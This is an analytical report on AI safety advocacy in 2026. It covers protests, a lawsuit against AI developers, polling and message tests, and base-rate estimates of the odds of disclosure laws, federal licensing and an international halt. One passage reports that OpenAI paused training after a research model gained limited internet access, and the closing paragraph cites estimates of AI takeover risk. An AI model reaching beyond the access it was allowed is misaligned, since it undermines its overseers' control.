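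Street protests are growing from a very low base. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that about 300 people marched past the London offices of AI companies in late February 2026, and calls it the largest AI protest yet in Britain. A protest the previous summer drew only a few dozen. In March, marchers in San Francisco asked the heads of AI companies to promise to pause if their competitors did too. Neither march won a public commitment.

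Most research on protest doesn't apply to crowds this small. Studies of maximalist campaigns include only those with at least 1,000 participants, and the Tea Party rallies drew more than 400,000 people. Many of the London marchers came because of data centres, water use or the threat to artists' work, so fewer than 300 were there mainly because of catastrophic risk.

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and cites cyberattacks by AI systems along with the companies' own warnings.

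To sue under that law, a plaintiff must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may meet this requirement. Winning an order to halt development would be much harder, because a state judge would have to shut down the main business of some of the world's richest companies over harms that mostly haven't happened yet.

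Unlike a lawsuit over a building project's permit, this one is unlikely to delay anything while it is pending, because the companies can keep training new models unless the judge orders them to stop. The suit could still be useful if it forces the companies to hand over internal documents, as earlier lawsuits forced tobacco companies to do.

### Victories that belong to someone else

The most one-sided results of 2026 came from campaigns against data centres, which focused mainly on electricity bills, water and air pollution rather than AI safety. On 3 November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

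Some safety campaigners welcome these votes because fewer data centres could slow AI progress. But voters who reject a data centre over its water use may be content to see it built 50 miles away. They might also accept one that paid for its own power plant and recycled its water. Safety advocates can't assume that people who voted this way would support an AI testing law.

The EU's new ban on AI tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent is another example. After a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, legislators added the ban to the law that delayed the high-risk rules. They were responding quickly to visible victims, and campaigners against sexual abuse deserve more credit for the ban than people worried about superintelligence.

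Companies have also paused work for their own reasons. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training in August 2026. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The 2023 letter had called for a verifiable pause of at least six months by all the leading developers, whereas OpenAI paused alone for those 11 days and decided for itself when to resume.

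Campaigners may have made pausing easier to imagine, and some heads of AI companies now say they would support slower development. But an accident is enough to explain OpenAI's decision, and stopping to repair its security does not mean the company has accepted that anyone else may tell it to stop.

### The election and the polls

Both sides spent heavily before the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports candidates with a "pro-AI agenda", launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation.

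Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and many of them want to regulate AI. But *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) points out that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. The party out of power usually gains seats in midterms, so the result isn't evidence that spending by safety groups worked. President Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes.

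Polls show broad support for caution. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, most American adults said AI is developing too fast. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72% of people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62% in 2023. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for a ban at the time, 64% of Americans said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. That 64% combines people who would never allow the technology with people who would allow it once it was proven safe, and the second group might disagree with campaigners about what counts as proof.

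The movement is weaker on salience. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others. The survey is old for such a fast-moving subject, and AI systems have since caused several serious security incidents. But candidates in the 2026 midterms mostly talked about other things, which suggests that salience was still fairly low that autumn.

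### Which messages move people?

The Seismic Foundation also tested how campaigners might raise the issue's salience. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

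Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

This method gives precise rankings but doesn't measure absolute strength. One theme would have to come last whether all 18 messages would persuade many people to sign a petition or none would persuade anyone. The participants also only predicted what they would do. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the threat with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

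The small number of messages is a bigger weakness than the number of people. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence can pull a theme's average down sharply. In the mental health theme, a line about AI as a therapist did so badly that removing it raised the theme's score to zero, the midpoint of the scale. A different writer might have produced a better message about extinction.

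Trippenbach and colleagues argue for messages about jobs and children, and two of the four work for the foundation that promotes this approach. Part of their explanation is that reminders of death make people defensive. Psychologists have struggled to confirm this theory, and Many Labs 4, a large attempt to repeat one of its classic experiments, found no effect.

Some results are more favourable to warnings about catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. Research by Social Change Lab, which Transformer saw before publication, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most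 likely to make people see AI as a threat. In the Seismic test, weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle.

The studies measured different things, so their findings can all be right. A warning can frighten someone without making them write to a legislator. None of the studies tested whether people recruited through worries about jobs would later support rules to prevent catastrophe. Those people might prefer retraining grants or a tax on automation, and a campaign that won those would have made AI a more prominent issue without reducing the risks that safety advocates care about most.

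### Counting the wins

| Type of demand | Cases | Won at some point | Still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Mandatory testing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Licensing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| International ban | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All proposals | 12 | 5 (42%) | 4 (33%) |
| Blocking someone else's proposal | 4 | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) |

Advocates won two of the four blocking cases, the budget bill and the defence bill, and lost the other two, Trump's executive order and the European delay. This count excludes the FRONTIER Act because its outcome is undecided and some advocates may want it to pass.

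The 33% is imprecise because it is based on only 12 proposals. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 65%. They were not chosen at random, because they are the demands that became well known.

The rate also depends on how a researcher counts the cases. The four state disclosure bills are so similar that Burstein and colleagues might have treated them as a single policy proposal, in which case only two of nine proposals (22%) would still stand. Leaving out the lawsuit and the superintelligence ban, which have no deadline and could still succeed, would raise the rate from 33% to 40%. Someone who judged the RAISE Act by the bill that New York's legislature first passed might call it a defeat, which would lower the rate from 33% to 25%.

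Failures missing from this count could matter more than any of these choices. Legislators in other states have introduced safety bills that attracted little attention, and only about one in ten state AI bills became law in 2025. If ten more disclosure bills failed unnoticed, advocates have won 4 of 15 such demands instead of 4 of 5.

The blocking rate depends even more on how the cases are counted. Excluding the European delay, on the view that it had little to do with catastrophic risk, gives two wins in three. Treating the three federal attempts as one long fight, which advocates are winning so far, gives one in two. Crediting safety advocates with the data-centre votes would give about 42 wins in 45, but nearly all of those were won by people worried about their water and electricity bills.

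Disclosure rules have clearly done better than anything more demanding, and progress was quick, with only about 20 months between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. Advocates have won none of the five demands for licensing, a pause or a ban, but five cases are too few to tell how poor the odds are. If each demand had an independent 30% chance of success, all five would still fail about 17% of the time, compared with about 59% if each had a 10% chance. The record so far is therefore about 3.5 times as likely under the lower figure, or less if the two undecided demands are left out.

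## What chance of success do these rates imply for AI safety advocacy?

AI safety groups want, among other things, state laws that make developers publish safety plans, a federal licence for the most capable ("frontier") models, and an international halt to building stronger ones. The historical rates give a rough estimate of the chance of each between December 2026 and December 2029. Some plans for making AI safe depend on what happens in that period. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, relies on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers.

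Several of the samples are tiny, and raw rates from tiny samples mislead. If a movement has won all three of its campaigns, its success rate is 100%, but nobody should be certain that it will win the fourth. A standard correction adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss:

smoothed rate = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

Here s is the number of wins and n the number of cases, so three wins out of three become 80%. The correction hardly changes estimates from large samples, but it pulls those from small samples towards 50%, which is a problem when success is rare. AI safety groups have won none of their four demands for a pause or a ban, yet the formula gives a success rate of 17%, entirely because of the one win it adds to every record. Larger samples from other fields are a safer basis for estimating the chance of a halt.

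The table converts each smoothed rate to a three-year rate with the annual hazard formula, except where the text explains otherwise. The weights are judgements about how closely each class resembles the demand.

| Demand | Reference class | Wins | Smoothed rate | Within three years | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State disclosure law | State disclosure bills that AI safety groups backed | 3 of 4 | 67% | 67% | 1/3 |
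| | All state AI bills in 2025 | About 100 of 1,000 | 10% a year | 27% | 1/3 |
| | State bills on childhood obesity | 17% of 717 | 17% a bill | 43% | 1/3 |
| Federal licensing | Lobbying issues where the White House defended existing policy | 3 of 18 | 20% in four years | 15% | 1/2 |
| | Lobbying issues where the defenders were much richer | 1 of 7 | 22% in four years | 17% | 1/4 |
| | Californian bills to tax sugary drinks | 0 of 11 | 8% a bill | 11% | 1/4 |
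| US agreement to a halt | Democracies with no working nuclear power plant | 7 of 18 | 40% in about 50 years | 3% | 2/3 |
| | Proposals to end tobacco sales | 2 of 22 | 13% a proposal | 13% | 1/3 |

### A state disclosure law

If campaigners pick one state that has no such law, the three classes together give a 46% chance that it passes one within three years.

The bills that safety groups backed are the most similar cases, but they are also the ones that became well known, and the first states to act were probably the easiest. Each fight lasted about a year. Treating 67% as a yearly rate would give 96% over three years, but four cases are far too few to support that much confidence, so the table shows 67%. The other two rows assume that campaigners bring the bill back every year and that each attempt is independent, which is optimistic. On the other hand, many of the AI bills in 2025 had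 nobody pushing them.

If ten similar bills died unnoticed, safety groups have won 3 of 14 rather than 3 of 4. Using that record lowers the overall estimate from 46% to 32%. A reasonable range is 25% to 70%.

Congress could still override the law. Baumgartner and colleagues' lobbying model gives state laws about a 27% chance of surviving three years if the White House pushes for an override until January 2029 and the next president stays neutral. Congress has dropped both overrides that Republican leaders tried to attach to larger bills. That record gives a smoothed 75% chance of blocking each new attempt, and so a 42% chance of blocking three more. With Democrats about to control both chambers, a 50% chance of avoiding an override seems fair. That leaves a 23% chance that a new state law passes and is still enforceable at the end of 2029.

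A federal override of state AI laws wouldn't always be a defeat for safety groups. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override those laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Safety groups might gladly give up a few state disclosure laws in exchange for those protections.

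### Federal licensing

Binding licensing would bar developers from releasing a frontier model until a federal agency approved it. The classes give a 15% chance of major change within three years. The White House class gets half the weight because the president's position was the best predictor in the lobbying data, and President Trump will be in office for about two of the three years.

The estimate depends heavily on that choice. On issues where the administration opposed the existing policy, the policy changed significantly in eight of 12 cases, or 54% over three years after smoothing. Using this class instead of the first raises the total from 15% to 34%.

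But two of the three classes count policy changes in general, and Congress has milder options than licensing. Members have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The Senate draft would let the government block a model it found unsafe, whereas licensing would require the developer to show first that the model was safe. California and New York both ended up with weaker laws than safety groups had asked for. If half of the major changes stopped short of licensing, the chance of licensing would be about 7%.

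### An international halt

A halt needs several governments to agree, so the estimate starts with the United States. The nuclear and tobacco reference classes imply a 6% chance that it agrees to stop its own companies. This is probably too high, because the estimated chance of licensing is only 7%, and a government that wouldn't license AI developers would be unlikely to shut down their main work.

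It would be wrong to multiply 6% by another 6% for China. Each country's decision depends on the other's, and China would be far more likely to stop if the United States had already offered to. The right calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(halt) = P(US agrees) × P(China agrees, if the US does) × P(other states join and inspections work, if both do)

With 6% for the first term, 40% for the second and 50% for the third, the chance of a halt is about 1.2%. Using only the nuclear class for the first term would give 0.6%, and using only the tobacco class 2.5%. The last two terms are guesses, and they matter more than the choice of class. If both were 20%, the chance would be about 0.25%, and if both were 80%, about 4%.

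At a summit in September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments at least agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think neither country is ready to slow down. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. That is plausible, since enemies have signed arms treaties before, but the brakes have to exist first. Fudan University describes a proposal for leading laboratories in several countries to pause together, subject to verification.

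### What sets AI apart

Past campaigns can't fully account for what is unusual about AI, but the classes already include some of its features, and counting those twice would distort the result. For example, AI companies are very rich, but so were the defenders in the second licensing class. Leading the Future, the industry's network of political committees, claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. That money lowers the odds of licensing and of a halt, but the evidence on how much is weak, because only seven of the 98 lobbying issues had a similar imbalance.

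If dangerous systems arrive soon, advocacy that succeeds late may be worthless. In September 2026, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at 10%, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, responded to warnings like this by arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence.

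Suppose a campaign has a 4% chance of winning each year, and that each year without a win there is a 20% chance that it becomes too late. Its chance of winning in time is then 9% within three years, compared with 12% if there were no deadline, and 17% over the long run. A doubter who put the yearly chance of running out of time at 2% would get a long-run chance of 68%. A short deadline therefore changes a three-year forecast only slightly, but it rules out the strategy that worked for suffragists, who kept campaigning through repeated defeats until society changed. Nobody has good evidence for the yearly chance of running out of time.

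Rapid technical change makes a given win worth less, because a bill that takes three years to pass may regulate the wrong thing. Limits tied to a particular level of ability clearly have this problem. The 2023 pause letter, for example, asked developers to stop at the level of GPT-4, which companies passed long ago. Disclosure rules are affected less, because a developer can write a new safety plan for each system.

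**Rivalry with China** pushes strongly against a halt and somewhat against licensing. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown that month, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI too much as a competitive tool to take aggressive action together. The evidence is fairly strong because leaders state the motive openly, though governments' statements before a crisis are a poor guide to how they would respond to it.

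Some AI developers are already asking for regulation, whereas DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for more than a decade before supporting them. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei said that transparency laws were no longer enough and that frontier models should go through technical testing, as aircraft do. In July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing down (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

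This support improves the odds of testing rules and probably of licensing. The evidence is moderate, because a company can back a rule in public and still weaken the draft, as tobacco companies have done. Support from a rich company also arouses suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would say Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026) reports that Sacks, an investor, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

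**A focusing event.** An accident could change the odds more than anything else on this list. If there is a 25% chance of a serious AI accident within three years, and an accident would raise the chance of licensing from 7% to 30%, the overall chance would be about 13%. Accidents also prompted some of the 98 lobbying issues, so the 7% already includes part of this effect. The evidence is weak because nobody has counted the accidents that led to no new law. An accident could also make a halt less likely if each government blamed the other.

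The developers' support and the chance of an accident justify raising the estimate for licensing from 7% to about 10%, with a range of 3% to 30%. The conditional probabilities for a halt already include the rivalry with China, so that estimate stays at about 1%, with a range of 0.2% to 5%. The estimate for disclosure stays at 46% because developers have stopped fighting most disclosure laws, but the remaining states are probably harder to win.

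### Does AI safety need a mass movement?

None of these classes consists of protest movements, and some people in the field think AI safety shouldn't try to become one. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that an organised popular movement would do more harm than good.

Leicht's main reason is that useful AI policy keeps changing. Experts can drop an outdated demand, but a movement's members commit to specific goals and may see a change as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but AI safety has no similar measure. Leicht therefore expects a movement to keep pressing old demands or shift to more popular causes, such as opposition to technology companies in general.

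He also thinks a movement would damage what safety groups already have. In his account, 99 senators rejected the freeze on state AI laws partly because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If donors had visibly organised that opposition, the freeze's supporters could have dismissed it as fake. The same donors might also fund both protesters and policy experts, so the public would struggle to tell them apart. A radical flank hurts moderates when the public can't distinguish between the two.

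AI safety advocacy already faces this risk of association. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack but still had to account for its link to him, even though it didn't control his actions.

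Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with larger groups. He argues that Congress will pass AI laws anyway, and that whoever turns up organised will shape them. His argument is the best reply to Leicht's worry that popular causes will crowd out extinction risk. Extinction already came last among the themes in the Seismic Foundation's message test, so it has no place on the agenda for other causes to take.

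Leicht's best reply is that safety groups can find allies without building a movement. He favours narrow organisations that speak for a particular group, such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. The coalition that defeated the freeze on state laws was much like the kind of alliance he describes.

Leicht is less convincing on flexibility. He cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as a movement that couldn't transfer its supporters to another cause, but many of them later regrouped behind Nigel Farage's Reform UK, with immigration as the main issue. A movement can change its demands if it keeps the same opponent, though the new demands may not be the ones experts would choose.

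Some people who want to reach the public still think it is too early to march. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* describes protest as a cascade, in which some people will come whatever the turnout and others only if enough people are there. Suppose 30 people would march regardless and another 70 would join a crowd of at least 50. Only 30 will turn up, however many marches the organisers hold. If publicity raises the first group to 50, the next march will draw 120. A PauseAI organiser replied that small protests are the only way to get large ones, but said attendance in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40. Those figures fit the cascade model better than a model of steady growth.

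The dispute affects the odds less than its intensity suggests. Gamson's 53 protest groups won 49% of the time, and smoothing doesn't change that figure. If a typical group needed ten years, which is only a guess, its chance of winning within three would be about 18%, close to the 15% rate for major federal change in the lobbying reference classes.

Which side is right probably depends on the demand. Safety groups won disclosure laws in three states mainly by lobbying, so Leicht's approach works for demands of that size. It has not won anything close to a halt, and a government seems unlikely to impose one on its richest companies unless many voters want it. But mass movements are slow. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, though according to Transformer, the campaign's main committee was founded in 1787, two decades before Britain banned the slave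 trade.

### Published odds

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, has published much higher odds. It told potential donors that $50 million a year would give it about a 10% chance of winning a ban within a few years, and that $500 million would give it about 30%. It explained in a footnote that these probabilities came mostly from gut feeling. Critics objected that ControlAI hadn't shown why the second figure should be 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%, and that it had no forecasting record to justify trusting its guesses.

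ControlAI replied that two of its staff had guessed separately and both arrived at about 10%. That adds little, since they work on the same campaign and have seen the same evidence. The footnote also lists six barriers:

- The organisation stays healthy while growing very fast.
- Its cost estimates hold up.
- The approach works at a larger scale, and donors keep paying.
- The issue becomes one of the ten most important to the public in the United States and two or three other major countries.
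- Governments understand the risk well enough to ask for the right thing.
- The result is a ban that the major powers join, or that a coalition can enforce on those that don't.

For AI safety advocacy to have a 10% chance of clearing all six barriers, its chance of clearing each one, given that it cleared the earlier ones, has to average about 68%. For a 30% chance, the average has to be 82%. If the chance at each barrier is 50%, the overall chance is 1.6%. The chances of clearing the fourth and sixth barriers look much lower than 68%.

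A ControlAI staff member made the fair objection that a forecaster can push any probability towards zero by adding more steps, and that people often forget that clearing one barrier makes the next one easier to clear. For example, if AI became a top issue in four major countries, a treaty would be far more likely than it is now. But there are only six barriers, and ControlAI chose them.

ControlAI's best evidence is that about half of the British lawmakers it briefed, more than 110, signed its statement. Lawmakers risk little by signing a statement, though. American states adopted resolutions on childhood obesity far more often than rules on school food and vending machines, and a ban on superintelligence would cost far more than those rules.

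Trends in political attention can mislead in the same way. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, a number that has doubled about every five and a half months. If that rate continued, all 535 members would have done so by the spring of 2028. But the essay finds only about three who push for safety even at some personal disadvantage, and passing a law requires such members.

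Forecasting sites are a useful check because their users aren't raising money for a campaign. Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) gave a 0.1% chance that either would require licences for training large models before 2026. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* had a final crowd forecast of 1% for a substantive federal AI law before 2026. Neither law passed, but final forecasts are easy when the deadline is close. Accurate forecasts from two years earlier would be stronger evidence of the crowds' skill.

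Forecasts are higher when they cover a longer period. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 26% chance of at least one new safety requirement on AI companies by the end of that year. If the rate stayed the same, the chance over three years would be about 74%. Another Manifold market gave 82% for federal testing requirements by 2028. These figures don't contradict a 10% chance of licensing, because an executive order that required companies to report one type of accident would be enough for the first market to resolve yes. Manifold's users also bet play money, and some questions have few traders. In November 2025, the very small market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gave a 38% chance that Congress would override state AI laws within about a year, which it has not done with a month left.

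### The chance of passing and the difference advocacy makes

Even with a correct forecast that a policy will pass, a donor doesn't know what a donation would achieve. If a ban had a 10% chance with ControlAI's $50 million and an 8% chance without it, the money would add two percentage points, at $25 million a year per point. If the ban had no chance without the money, each point would cost $5 million a year. Later donations would then achieve much less per dollar than the first ones, because by ControlAI's own figures, going from $50 million to $500 million would add 20 points at $22.5 million each.

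The lobbying data allow a rough estimate of how much resources matter. Groups seeking change had a 17% chance of success within two years if their resources were relatively poor and 32% if they were relatively rich, so the odds were about 2.3 times as high for the richer groups. If each central estimate is midway between the chances of a poorly funded and a well-funded campaign, applying the same odds ratio gives the gap between the two.

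| Demand | Chance within three years | Range | Gap between poorly and well-funded campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| State disclosure law passes | 46% | 25–70% | 20 points |
| Federal licensing | 10% | 3–30% | 8 points |
| International halt | 1% | 0.2–5% | 0.8 points |

The gaps are probably too large. They come from a correlation that disappeared over four years for groups seeking change, and matching AI companies' resources would cost far more than winning a typical lobbying fight. The gaps also apply to a whole side, so one organisation would account for only part of them.

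A one-point gain in one policy's chance of success could still be worth more than a 20-point gain for another, if the first policy would prevent much more harm. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with today's level of effort and 7% under a strong international agreement to slow down, though he has since reduced the difference. On his original figures, raising the chance of such an agreement by one percentage point would cut the risk of takeover by about 0.4 points. For someone who thinks today's risk is only 1% and that an agreement would reduce it by the same proportion, the cut would be less than 0.01 points.
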